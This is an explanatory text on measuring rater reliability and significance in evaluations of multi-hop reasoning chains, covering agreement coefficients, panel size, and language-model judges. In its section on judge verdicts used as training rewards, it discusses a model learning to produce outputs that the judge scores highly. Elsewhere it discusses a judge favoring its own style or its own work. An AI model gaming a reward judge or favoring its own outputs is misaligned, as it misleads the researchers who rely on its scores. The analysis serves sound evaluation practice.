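| Combine given facts into a final answer | 97.3% | 9.2 seconds |
| Say whether a question needs one fact or several | 67.9% | 11.0 seconds |

Workers were nearly perfect at combining facts that someone else had found, but much worse at noticing that a question needed several facts. Guessing would have scored 50% on that task, and they had just practiced on similar questions. Each task had only about six questions, so the percentages could easily change with different questions.

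When reading the paragraphs, workers confused people with similar names and answered with a person when the question asked for a date. When splitting questions, they often left out the final comparison, apparently because it seemed obvious. Raters who make the same mistakes could confuse two earls of Exeter or miss that a chain lacks a step.

A larger panel doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes, even when raters make them independently. Suppose a false chain deserves a 1, but 40% of raters miss the fault and give it a 5. As more raters are added, the average will settle at 2.6 rather than 1, because mistakes about a chain that deserves the lowest score can only raise the average. Raters who miss faults therefore help whichever system has more of them, which in the printed cases was SRERC. Graduate students may well be more careful than crowd workers, but Fu and colleagues report no test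 of how many faults their raters could find.

Training and qualification tests are the obvious remedies. Gienapp and colleagues also used a program called MACE, which estimates each worker's competence from all the judgments and gives more weight to the better workers. MACE has no answer key, so it relies on agreement among workers. If most of a panel shares a bias, it could underestimate the competence of a rater who doesn't.

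Researchers can separate skill from bias by planting known faults in chains and varying what surrounds them. A rater who misses a false "grandfather" relation in every chain needs training. If a rater catches it when the final answer is wrong but misses it when the answer is right, the rater has the skill and the answer is biasing the score.

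## How far can a small panel be trusted?

Even seven careful, unbiased students would disagree about some chains. SRERC's lead of 4.22 to 4.03 could reflect better chains, or it could come from the particular students and questions that Fu and colleagues picked. Agreement coefficients show how far raters apply the same standard, and significance tests show whether a gap between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce.

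### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high by chance. Two raters who each said "yes" to a random 95% of triples, without reading them, would agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two students check whether the paragraphs support each of 200 triples:

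| | Second student says yes | Second student says no |
|---|---|---|
| First student says yes | 183 | 7 |
| First student says no | 7 | 3 |

The two raters agree on 186 of 200 triples, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.93. Each says yes to 190 triples, or 95%. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both would say no with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.26.

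Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For these two students it is 0.265, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it allows for missing ratings and can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

For scores such as Fu and colleagues' 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the chains:

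ICC = σ²_chain / (σ²_chain + σ²_rater + σ²_error)

The σ²_rater term covers differences in severity between raters. Some versions of the ICC leave it out, which makes sense when every rater scores both systems, because severity then cancels in the comparison. The ICC also depends on how much the chains vary in quality. If nearly all are good, σ²_chain is small and the ICC is low even when the raters make few errors.

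### When almost every answer is yes

The two students agreed 93% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.26. If each had said yes to half the triples, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86. When most answers are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

*ragR* (2026) is an extreme case. Two annotators checked 30 statements and disagreed on one. One of them had marked every statement as supported, so kappa was exactly 0. If both had done so, kappa would have been undefined (0 divided by 0).

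Some researchers therefore report an adjusted coefficient called PABAK, which *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives as 2p_o − 1. For the two students it is 0.86. But PABAK is only raw agreement on another scale, and here it would hide how rarely the students rejected the same triples. Each rejected ten, but they had only three rejections in common. Both students give the same estimate of how many triples have support, 95%, but their judgments are of little use for finding the unsupported ones.

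Specific agreement measures how well two raters agree on each answer separately. For a given answer, it is twice the number of items on which both raters gave that answer, divided by the total number of times they gave it. It is 366/380, or 96%, for "yes" and 6/20, or 30%, for "no".

An agreement coefficient can be high even when the labels are lopsided. Chu and colleagues had pairs of annotators separate real reasoning steps from filler such as headings. Although 95.1% of the labels fell in one category, alpha was 0.989 because the annotators agreed so consistently.

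Kappa also depends on which items are chosen. For *Hippo* (2026), two annotators judged whether an AI agent had completed a web task by luck in each of 200 cases. They agreed on 195, with a kappa of 0.95. The researchers had picked the cases so that an automatic judge had flagged exactly half. If only 5% had been lucky successes, the same 97.5% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.74.

### Two similar coefficients, two different panels

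Before releasing R4C, Inoue and colleagues asked three workers per chain whether they could answer the question from the chain alone. The majority said yes for 95.2% of the chains, and alpha was 0.263. If individual workers said yes about as often as the majorities did, two workers would agree on roughly 93% of chains, as the two students above did. On 1,000 training questions, the majority said yes for 96.0%, and alpha fell to 0.173. The same calculation gives a raw agreement of about 94%, so the lower alpha doesn't indicate worse rating.

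The WikiHop dataset, from *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, has a similar coefficient for a different reason. Its crowd workers judged whether each fact followed from the documents, was likely, or did not follow, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.253. Among chains with a majority judgment, 59.8% were rated "follows", 14.2% "likely" and 25.9% "does not follow". With answers this spread out, chance agreement is only about 44%, so a kappa of 0.253 corresponds to raw agreement of about 58%.

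Both papers call their raters' agreement "fair" on the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, although one panel agreed on nearly every judgment and the other disagreed on about two in five.

| Panel | Distribution of answers | Coefficient | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4C, three workers per chain | 95% yes | Alpha 0.263 | About 93% (estimated) |
| WikiHop, three workers per chain | 60%, 14% and 26% | Kappa 0.253 | About 58% (estimated) |
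| WorldTree V2, two teachers per fact | Four levels of relevance | Kappa 0.46 | 61% |

WikiHop's workers also judged whether a reader needed one document or several, and their agreement on this had a kappa of 0.281. When judging whether the fact followed, all three workers gave different answers for 9.5% of chains. If they had answered at random in the same proportions, all three would have differed for about 13%.

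Even so, noisy majority votes can pick out better questions on average, although any single label may be wrong. The researchers built a stricter test set from questions where at least two workers said that the fact followed from the documents and that several documents were needed. BiDAF, a reading model of the time, scored 49.7% on this set and 42.9% on the full one, while random guessing scored less than a point higher on the stricter set.

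The last row shows the science teachers who rated facts for Jansen and colleagues. Their raw agreement was close to that of WikiHop's workers, but their kappa was much higher because a four-level scale makes chance agreement less likely. This kappa also counts a 2 against a 3 as a full disagreement, but 88% of the teachers' disagreements differed by only one point, so their ratings were within one point of each other on about 95% of facts.

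The teachers said they mostly differed over where one level ended and the next began, because some preferred fuller explanations than others. Jansen and colleagues averaged the two ratings and rounded up. A fact that one teacher called irrelevant and the other called extra detail counted as relevant, so the rounding will have added to the 80,600 relevant facts they found outside the gold explanations.

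### Panels that rate model reasoning

Agreement among raters in recent studies of model reasoning ranges from near-perfect to none, depending partly on what the raters are asked to judge. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three of the authors judged 200 reasoning chains for sycophancy, meaning the model went along with a user's false claim. They agreed closely on whether the reasoning went along with the claim, but far less on how it did so. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), four annotators labeled 100 reasoning traces from models that control robots. Their average kappa was 0.53 on one of five kinds of link in those traces.

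In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on 25 traces. They also disagreed more about the links between steps than about the steps themselves. Their agreement (PABAK) reached 0.976 for single steps but ranged from 0.737 to 0.913 for links.

The lowest agreement figures come from *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026). Three raters scored 200 responses from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness", which in that paper means support from the supplied evidence. Two raters gave the same score 22.2% of the time, against 21.7% expected by chance. Chance agreement this low means the raters used all five points about equally often, so lopsided scores can't explain the result. All three agreed on 4.5% of items, compared with the 4% that evenly spread random scores would have produced.

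| Study | Judgment | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Is the step supported? | 95.1% | Alpha 0.73 |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | Did the reasoning give in to the user? | 93% to 96% | Kappa 0.87 |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | How did it give in? | 55% to 62% | Kappa 0.35 to 0.46 |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | Are the labels on steps and links correct? | 92.6% | PABAK 0.85 |
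| Shin | How faithful is the response, from 1 to 5? | 22.2% | Kappa 0.01 |

Shin's raters used a scale with the same number of points as the students in 2021, and as far as anyone can tell, neither group had specialist training. Two of Shin's raters also rated another set of responses in Korean. Their average scores differed between the two languages by 0.8 points for one rater and 1.4 for the other, in opposite directions. The subject matter also changed with the language, so some of each shift may reflect real differences between the responses. Still, each shift is at least four times SRERC's lead, which is a good reason to have the same people rate both systems at the same time.

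A single disputed step can change the verdict on a whole chain. Chu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 95.1% of steps but on only 89.9% of verdicts about whether every step in a chain had support. An adjudicator had to review 31.7% of the responses.

A study with only one rater cannot measure disagreement. For *CrossTrace* (2026), the first author checked 678 reasoning steps and found none that were fabricated, but a second reader might have found some.

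### What more raters add

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much more stable a panel's average is than one rater's score. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size. With a correlation (r) of 0.26 between individual raters, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.51 (0.78/1.52), and a panel of seven has a reliability of 0.71 (1.82/2.56).

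| Reliability of one rater | Three raters | Seven raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 36 |
| 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4 |

The natural value for r is a single-rater ICC. Kappa is a fair substitute for yes-or-no answers but a rougher one for WikiHop's three options, and a majority vote isn't an average. So 0.51 is only a rough guide to how much to trust the WikiHop labels.

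The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. A bias that all seven students shared could make their scores correlate, and the formula would then count that correlation as reliability.

Fu and colleagues report no agreement figure, so we can't tell which row applies to their students. If their scores bunched near the top of the scale, a coefficient could have been very low even if the students largely agreed. For *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), three experts rated snippets of dialogue, and Fleiss's kappa was very low on the rating-scale questions, where most scores were 4 or 5. The paper treats this as an artifact of the skew and cites adjusted coefficients between 0.787 and 0.917 as evidence of strong agreement. The low kappa and the strong agreement can both be true, because the experts agreed that nearly everything was good but their scores give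 little information about which snippets were better.

Low reliability for single chains matters less when the aim is to compare two systems, because independent errors also average out over 400 questions.

### Is 4.22 really higher than 4.03?

Fu and colleagues give the scores as 4.22 ± 0.52 and 4.03 ± 0.58 without explaining the ±. It is probably a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, but they don't say which values they calculated it from. These could be the scores of the 400 chains from each system or the seven students' average scores.

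The choice decides whether the result is convincing. A t statistic divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary by luck. For two separate groups of n scores each:

t = (4.22 − 4.03) / √(0.52²/n + 0.58²/n)

If n is 400, the standard error is 0.039 and t is about 4.9, a value that would almost never occur by chance. If n is only 7, the standard error rises to 0.29 and t falls to about 0.65. Values at least that far from zero would occur by chance more than half the time.

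CRERC's accuracy gives a rough check on what the ± describes. Across the four question types, about 72% of its answers were right on the development set. If chains with wrong answers scored g points lower on average, that difference alone would create a standard deviation of g × √(0.72 × 0.28), or 0.45g. If the ± of 0.58 is the standard deviation across chains, g can therefore be at most about 1.3 points. That would be a rather lenient penalty, since the answer was part of what the students scored. If the ± describes the students' averages instead, g has no such limit. The check counts slightly against the across-chains reading, which favors SRERC, but the students may well have been lenient.

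#### The effect of pairing

Because the same students apparently scored both systems on the same questions, the right test takes the difference within each pair, which cancels out the effect of a hard question or a strict student. If the paired scores have a correlation of c, the variance of their difference is:

0.52² + 0.58² − 2c × 0.52 × 0.58

The stronger the correlation, the smaller the variance and the larger t becomes.

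| Correlation between paired scores | t over 400 questions | t over seven students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Needed for significance at the 5% level | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The lead is significant in every row when tested over 400 questions, but over seven students it is significant only if the correlation between their average scores for CRERC and SRERC exceeds about 0.94. Students who rated CRERC highly would also have to rate SRERC highly, with a nearly constant gap between the two averages. This pattern could easily have occurred, since strict raters tend to be strict with everything.

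Fu and colleagues could have answered this by also reporting how many of the seven students gave SRERC the higher average. If students were equally likely to favor either system, all seven would favor the same one only 1.6% of the time. At least six would agree 12.5% of the time, so a six-to-one split would be weak evidence.

### New questions or new students?

The two columns of t values come from a test over questions and a test over students. The test over questions shows whether these seven students would still prefer SRERC on another 400 questions, while the test over students shows whether another seven students would prefer it on these 400. Knowing which system people find better requires a test that generalizes to new students and new questions at once.

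Published intervals often account for only one source of uncertainty. Chu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.706 to 0.744 for their alpha on step soundness. They calculated it by resampling the questions in their data 2,000 times, always with the same annotators' labels. The narrow interval therefore shows how alpha might change with other questions, but not how it might change with six other annotators.

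To cover both, let s be the number of students, q the number of questions and N the number of paired judgments, in which one student scores both chains for one question. The variance of SRERC's average lead is then roughly:

σ²_S / s + σ²_Q / q + σ²_E / N

Here σ_S measures how much students differ in their preference for SRERC, σ_Q measures how much SRERC's lead varies between questions, and σ_E measures the remaining noise in a single paired judgment. Adding questions reduces the σ_Q and σ_E terms but not the σ_S term.

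Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The table uses illustrative values of 0.3 for σ_S, 0.5 for σ_Q and 0.8 for σ_E.

| Design | Paired judgments | Standard error | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 students, each rating all 400 questions | 2,800 | 0.117 | 0.33 |
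| 7 students, each rating all 4,000 questions | 28,000 | 0.114 | 0.32 |
| 28 students, each rating the same 100 questions | 2,800 | 0.077 | 0.22 |
| 28 students, each rating 100 of 400 questions | 2,800 | 0.064 | 0.18 |

Giving a panel of seven ten times as many questions hardly helps, but using four times as many students helps a great deal, even if the total amount of work stays the same. Only the last design could reliably detect a lead of 0.19, and each chain in it still gets seven ratings. The true figures for the smallest panels are somewhat worse than those shown, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes a large sample.

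More questions would also help in comparing systems on a single question type. If the ± in the 2021 paper gives the variation across chains and the paired correlation is 0.5, that panel could detect a difference of about 0.15 with 100 questions of one type. Fu and colleagues had 100 of each type, so they could probably have tested whether SRERC also led on inference questions, where its printed chains are worst.

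### Repeating the evaluation

The most direct test of a panel is to repeat the study with other people. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Anya Belz and co-workers that show how rarely this is possible in language research. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, they estimated that other researchers could rerun only about 5% of human evaluations from public information, or about 20% with help from the original authors. When evaluations were rerun, both the scores and the conclusions often differed from the originals.

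The second paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describes a search for past evaluations that several laboratories could repeat together. Only 13% of the papers had few enough obstacles and enough obtainable information to make this possible. Belz and co-workers then selected experiments from these, but all except one had flaws that meant a rerun might not be worthwhile. Some teams repeat published evaluations through a shared task called ReproNLP, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite its 2024 results.

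Poor reporting is only part of the explanation. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) points out that an objective quality of a text may be hard to measure, or may not exist. This is more true of clarity than of grounding. A second panel should agree with the first on whether a paragraph names Dale Earnhardt as Kerry's father, but it could reasonably find a different chain easier to follow.

The 2021 ratings would be hard to repeat. Fu and colleagues released their code, so others could produce new chains, but the paper does not identify the 400 questions.

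### Figures to report

Chu and colleagues' agreement table is a good model. For every yes-or-no judgment it has the number of items, the share of the commonest answer, raw agreement, alpha with an interval, and specific agreement for each answer, all from before the adjudicator's review. A comparison of two systems needs a few more figures:

| Figure | What it would show about the 2021 ratings |
|---|---|
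| Raw agreement and a named coefficient, with an interval | Whether the students shared a standard |
| Share of ratings at each point from 1 to 5 | Whether scores bunched near the top |
| Specific agreement on any yes-or-no question | Whether students found the same faults |
| Each student's average for each system | How many of the seven preferred SRERC |
| What every ± measures, and over how many units | Whether t is nearer to 4.9 or 0.65 |
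| Average paired difference, with an interval for new students and new questions | How far the lead generalizes |
| The smallest difference the study could reliably detect | Whether seven students were enough |

The individual scores from 2021 would fit in a small file, since seven students rated 800 chains each, for a total of only 5,600 scores. If each score were labelled by student, system and question, anyone could use the file to calculate nearly everything in the table.

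## Can a language model do the rating?

In 2021 the seven students each had to read 800 chains. A language model can read that many much faster, and researchers can rerun it whenever they improve the instructions. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, or a verifier if it only accepts or rejects chains. In several recent tests, judges agreed with people on more than 90% of judgments, but some still accepted a large share of the faulty chains.

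### From prompt to score

A judge needs the same material as a human rater. To check grounding, a typical setup works like this:

1. The prompt defines "supported" and lists the allowed verdicts.
2. It gives the question, the paragraphs and the numbered steps of the chain.
3. The model returns a verdict for each step, ideally with the sentence it relied on.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

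SRERC's triple (Thayagam, came out, 1996) failed under evidence F1 because the gold label is "publication date". A language model judge can ignore the gold label and compare the triple with the paragraph. If the paragraph describes *Thayagam* as a 1996 film, it supports the triple. The same comparison should lead the judge to reject (Kerry Earnhardt, grandfather, Dale Earnhardt), because Kerry's article describes him as Dale's eldest son.

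This flexibility also lets through more wrong answers, as was already visible in 2023 when researchers used GPT-4 to grade short answers. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, GPT-4 accepted 89% of the answers that people had judged correct, while exact match accepted only 22%. But GPT-4 also accepted 13% of the wrong answers, and exact match accepted one of 239.

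The last step, combining the verdicts, matters more as chains get longer. If a judge rates 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it will get every verdict right for 90% of two-step chains but only 74% of six-step chains.

A judge that only compares steps with documents will also miss chains that are grounded in the documents but don't address the question. Chu and colleagues tested three existing tools of this kind, set to flag at most 5% of reliable responses. The best caught 11.0% of the 145 responses that failed even though every step had support. They then tested two judges without giving them the documents. One compared the question with the chain and caught 66.7% of the grounded chains with a wrong target. The other compared the chain with the answer and caught 56.5% of the cases where a grounded chain established the right answer but the model submitted a different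 one.

Judges usually read a finished chain. Kwon and colleagues instead have a verifier check each step as the model produces it, so that an unsupported name doesn't carry over into later steps.

### How often do judges agree with people?

*Clearing the FoG* used a language model as a verifier to build gold chains for WikiWebQuestions, a set of real questions with answers in Wikidata. A program listed the Wikidata paths from an entity in the question to the answer, and the verifier accepted or rejected each path. For the question of which town Justin Bieber grew up in, one path linked Bieber to Waterloo through Canada. The verifier rejected it because being in the same country doesn't show that he grew up in Waterloo.

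Three graduate annotators then judged 100 accepted and 100 rejected paths without seeing the verifier's verdicts. They agreed closely with one another (Fleiss's kappa of 0.91), and the verifier agreed with them on 93.0% of the paths. It wrongly accepted 6 paths and wrongly rejected 8, for a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.92.

The recall figure depends on the even split between accepted and rejected paths. A search through Wikidata could easily find many more bad paths than good ones. If the verifier rejected nine paths for each one it accepted, and 8% of those rejections were mistakes, its recall over all the paths would be only about 57%. The gold chains would then include few bad paths but leave out many good ones.

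Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, trained models to write a plan, a list of documents, reasoning with citations, and an answer. Their judge, Qwen3-Max, makes four yes-or-no checks on each of these traces. The paper calls the result "faithfulness", though the checks cover only consistency and grounding. Two experts made the same checks on 500 traces for MuSiQue questions:

| Check | Agreement between judge and people | Kappa |
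|---|---|---|
| Does the answer follow from the reasoning? | 96.0% | 0.86 |
| Does the reasoning follow the plan? | 94.2% | 0.81 |
| Do the cited documents support the claims? | 92.0% | 0.75 |
| Does the reasoning cite only the listed documents? | 90.0% | 0.70 |

Agreement was lowest on whether the documents a trace lists match the ones it uses, which is the check that needs the least judgment. In one printed example, the trace lists documents 8 and 4 but takes its answer from document 2, and the judge still passes it. A short program could compare the two sets of documents without error.

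Liu and colleagues combine the four checks inconsistently. Their formula averages them, but a trace printed in the paper scores 0 despite passing two. They also report that 69.7% of one small model's right answers came with fully faithful reasoning, although only 61.35% passed the check with the lowest pass rate. The individual checks are therefore easier to interpret than the overall score.

Chu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge and had people audit its verdicts on 360 responses from fine-tuned models. The next table separates the two kinds of error in all three studies, treating the human verdicts as correct.

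| Study and judgment | Raw agreement | Faulty items the judge passed | Good items it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clearing the FoG*, path supports the question | 93.0% | 6 of 98 (6%) | 8 of 102 (8%) |
| Liu and colleagues, claims have support | 92.0% | 23 of 103 (22%) | 17 of 397 (4%) |
| Chu and colleagues, every step has support | 95.8% | 14 of 35 (40%) | 1 of 325 (0.3%) |

The judge with the highest raw agreement missed the largest share of faults. Only about a tenth of the responses in that audit were faulty, so a judge could agree with people most of the time by passing nearly everything. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), which used judges to screen multi-hop questions about Indonesia, also reports better agreement on acceptable items than on unacceptable ones.

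Judges do worse on harder material. When Yadav and colleagues had a model assign their error categories, it agreed with people less on MuSiQue than on the two easier datasets. Chu and colleagues compared the share of responses that their judge and their annotators considered reliable, meaning that every step had support and the chain established the answer. The judge's share was lower than the annotators' by 0.12 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 1.70 on HotpotQA and 3.92 on MuSiQue. The judge in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) had an easier task, which was to classify whether a model had mostly tried to solve a math problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. Its kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, compared with 0.96 between the annotators.

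### Noise in the human labels

People also make mistakes, and these affect how good a judge looks. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, a rater is right with probability p, a judge is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A perfect judge would agree with a 90% accurate rater only 90% of the time. Two such raters would agree with each other 82% of the time, and a judge with 95% accuracy would agree with either of them 86% of the time. So a judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another. Comparing the judge with the majority verdict of three such raters reduces the noise, since the majority would be right 97% of the time.

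If the judge and the raters tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates the judge's accuracy. For example, both might accept a false step that sounds plausible.

A judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports both for a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, that classified 95 links between reasoning steps. The judge agreed with one of the paper's authors on 86.3% of links and with an outside reviewer on 81.1%, while those two people agreed with each other on 84.2%. By this measure the judge did about as well as a person. The paper's main figure, 85.3% agreement with its reference labels, is harder to interpret because those labels combine the two people's verdicts with those of another model, Claude Fable.

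In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), five people read a model's reasoning about images they couldn't see and predicted the model's answers. A language model judge did the same and agreed with them 83.3% of the time. Each person judged 50 different items, so there is no measure of how often people agree with each other, and 83.3% could be good or poor for this task. The judge predicted the model's answer correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for people. It may have read more carefully, or it may have filled gaps in the reasoning as the model that wrote it would. A judge that fills gaps this way will overlook missing steps that would stop a human reader.

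### A statistical test for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace human raters. It leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person did, or better. The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical.

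Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. With three ratings per item, their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of items, allowing repeats, and three human ratings for each.
2. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three ratings with the model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, R_h, and for the mixed panel, R_m.
4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

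The allowance ε is c(1 − R_h), where c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the researchers will accept. The default for c is 0.1, and the allowance shrinks for larger panels. If the human panel's alpha is 0.70, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to just above 0.67. For R4C's workers, whose alpha was 0.263, it may fall to about 0.19.

With a standard prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35.3%). Letting each judge use the best of five prompting methods raised this to 47.3%, but researchers would need human labels to identify that method. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The 20 datasets cover text, images, audio and video, so these pass rates are only a rough guide to how judges would do on evidence chains.

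Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. That rightly excludes a panel like Shin's, whose raters agreed no more often than expected by chance. It would also exclude the panel in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where three annotators checked whether steps of legal reasoning were present. They agreed on 97% of cases, but their kappa was 0.14 because nearly all the answers were the same.

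The test also can't detect a bias that the raters share. If all the students rated SRERC higher for repeating words from the question, a judge with the same habit could pass, while a judge without it could fail for disagreeing with them.

### Preferences for a style or for its own work

A judge might prefer text that resembles its own output. The audit by Chu and colleagues found a pattern that would fit this, although they did not set out to test for it. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also helped to build the data used to fine-tune some of the models. The share of responses it rated reliable was 1.85 points lower than the share people rated reliable for models without this fine-tuning, and 2.22 points higher for the fine-tuned models.

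Another possible explanation is that fine-tuned models write tidier chains whose faults are harder to spot. The judge was also lenient by 1.11 points with a model trained only on responses to the original questions. For the three methods that added altered questions and evidence built with GPT-5.6 Sol, the differences were 1.11, 2.22 and 4.44 points. With 90 responses per method, 1.11 points is a net difference of one response, so these figures can't show which explanation is right. Rescoring the same responses with a judge from another company would be a better test.

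A judge that is more lenient with some methods than others can still change a comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol and the human auditors agreed on which of the four training methods was best. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave two of the others the same score, 82.2%, while the auditors scored one of those two 3.3 points higher than the other.

A preference for certain wording is easier to measure in a language model judge than in a panel of human raters. The model can rate all three wordings of a triple in separate prompts, whereas a person who had seen one version would recognize the next. Researchers could therefore run the three-wording test suggested for human raters on thousands of true triples. If the model accepted "came out" more often than "was released in", researchers could change the prompt and repeat the test.

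### Verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. In *CRAFT*, the reward for a trace is the average of four scores: the judge's score and one each for format, choice of documents, and answer. Training could therefore reinforce the judge's mistakes. The judge passed 22% of the traces with unsupported claims, so a model could be rewarded for writing more such traces.

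The table shows the share of traces that the judge rated faithful, for a model with seven billion parameters.

| Dataset | Before training | Trained without the judge's score | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 58.25% | 71.20% | 80.35% |
| HotpotQA | 83.65% | 91.80% | 95.00% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.85% | 89.25% | 94.80% |

The other three rewards produced more than half of each gain. Qwen3-Max supplied both the training reward and these final scores, so some of the additional gain in the last column could come from learning to produce outputs that Qwen3-Max scores highly.

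Two results suggest that the gain doesn't come entirely from exploiting the judge. Adding the judge's score also raised exact match for answers, which doesn't depend on the judge, by about three points on each dataset. In the human check of 500 traces, people found the claims supported in 79.4%, close to the judge's 80.6%. But those traces all came from the model trained with the judge's score. Liu and colleagues would have needed to check traces from the model trained without that score to find out whether people would also see a nine-point improvement on MuSiQue.

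Where gold triples are available, counting them can work better. *Clearing the FoG* compared training agents on a judge's score with rewarding them for each gold triple they retrieved from the knowledge base. On GTSQA, a set of Wikidata questions with gold triples, agents trained with neither reward retrieved 51.4% of the triples. The judge's score raised this to 53.4% and the counting reward to 58.6%. This measure favors the counting reward, which targets it directly, but agents trained with that reward also answered more accurately, at 50.5% compared with 48.3%. Counting wouldn't work for SRERC, whose wording often doesn't match the gold triples.

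### Dividing the work between people and models

Having people recheck only the chains that a judge rejects saves effort, but it misses the bad chains that the judge passes. In the human check of *CRAFT*, people would have read 97 of the 500 traces for grounding and corrected 17 wrong rejections, raising accuracy from 92.0% to 95.4%. They would have missed the 23 ungrounded traces among the 403 that the judge passed.

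Another option is to have two language models judge each chain and send the chains they disagree on to human raters. This finds difficult cases with little human effort, but if both models accept the same false step, no rater will see it. Raters therefore also need to check a random sample of the chains on which the models agree.

A random sample can also correct a judge's overall figures. Let J be the share of chains that the judge passes, m the share of faulty chains that it passes, and f the share of good chains that it rejects. The true share of good chains is then:

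t = (J − m) / (1 − m − f)

The grounding check in *CRAFT* has an m of 0.223 and an f of 0.043. If the judge made errors at these rates on two systems, the gap between their scores would be only 73% of the true gap. If the rates differed between the systems, the scores could show a lead where none exists. Suppose 80% of CRERC's chains and 80% of SRERC's are grounded, and the judge never rejects a good one. If it passes 20% of CRERC's faulty chains and 40% of SRERC's, SRERC will appear to lead by four points. The human sample must therefore cover both systems, with a separate correction for each.

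For the 2021 comparison, a language model could rate the grounding of all 800 chains while two students independently checked a random 100 from each system. At four minutes per chain, the students would need about 27 hours in total, compared with 107 for checking every chain twice.

However, a sample of 100 chains might contain few faulty ones. If 10 were faulty and the judge passed 4 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 17% to 69%. Researchers could narrow this range by planting faults in chains that people had already approved, such as changing "father" to "grandfather". Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they can't replace the random sample. The students would still have to compare the chains for clarity themselves, because clarity here means what human readers find easy to follow.
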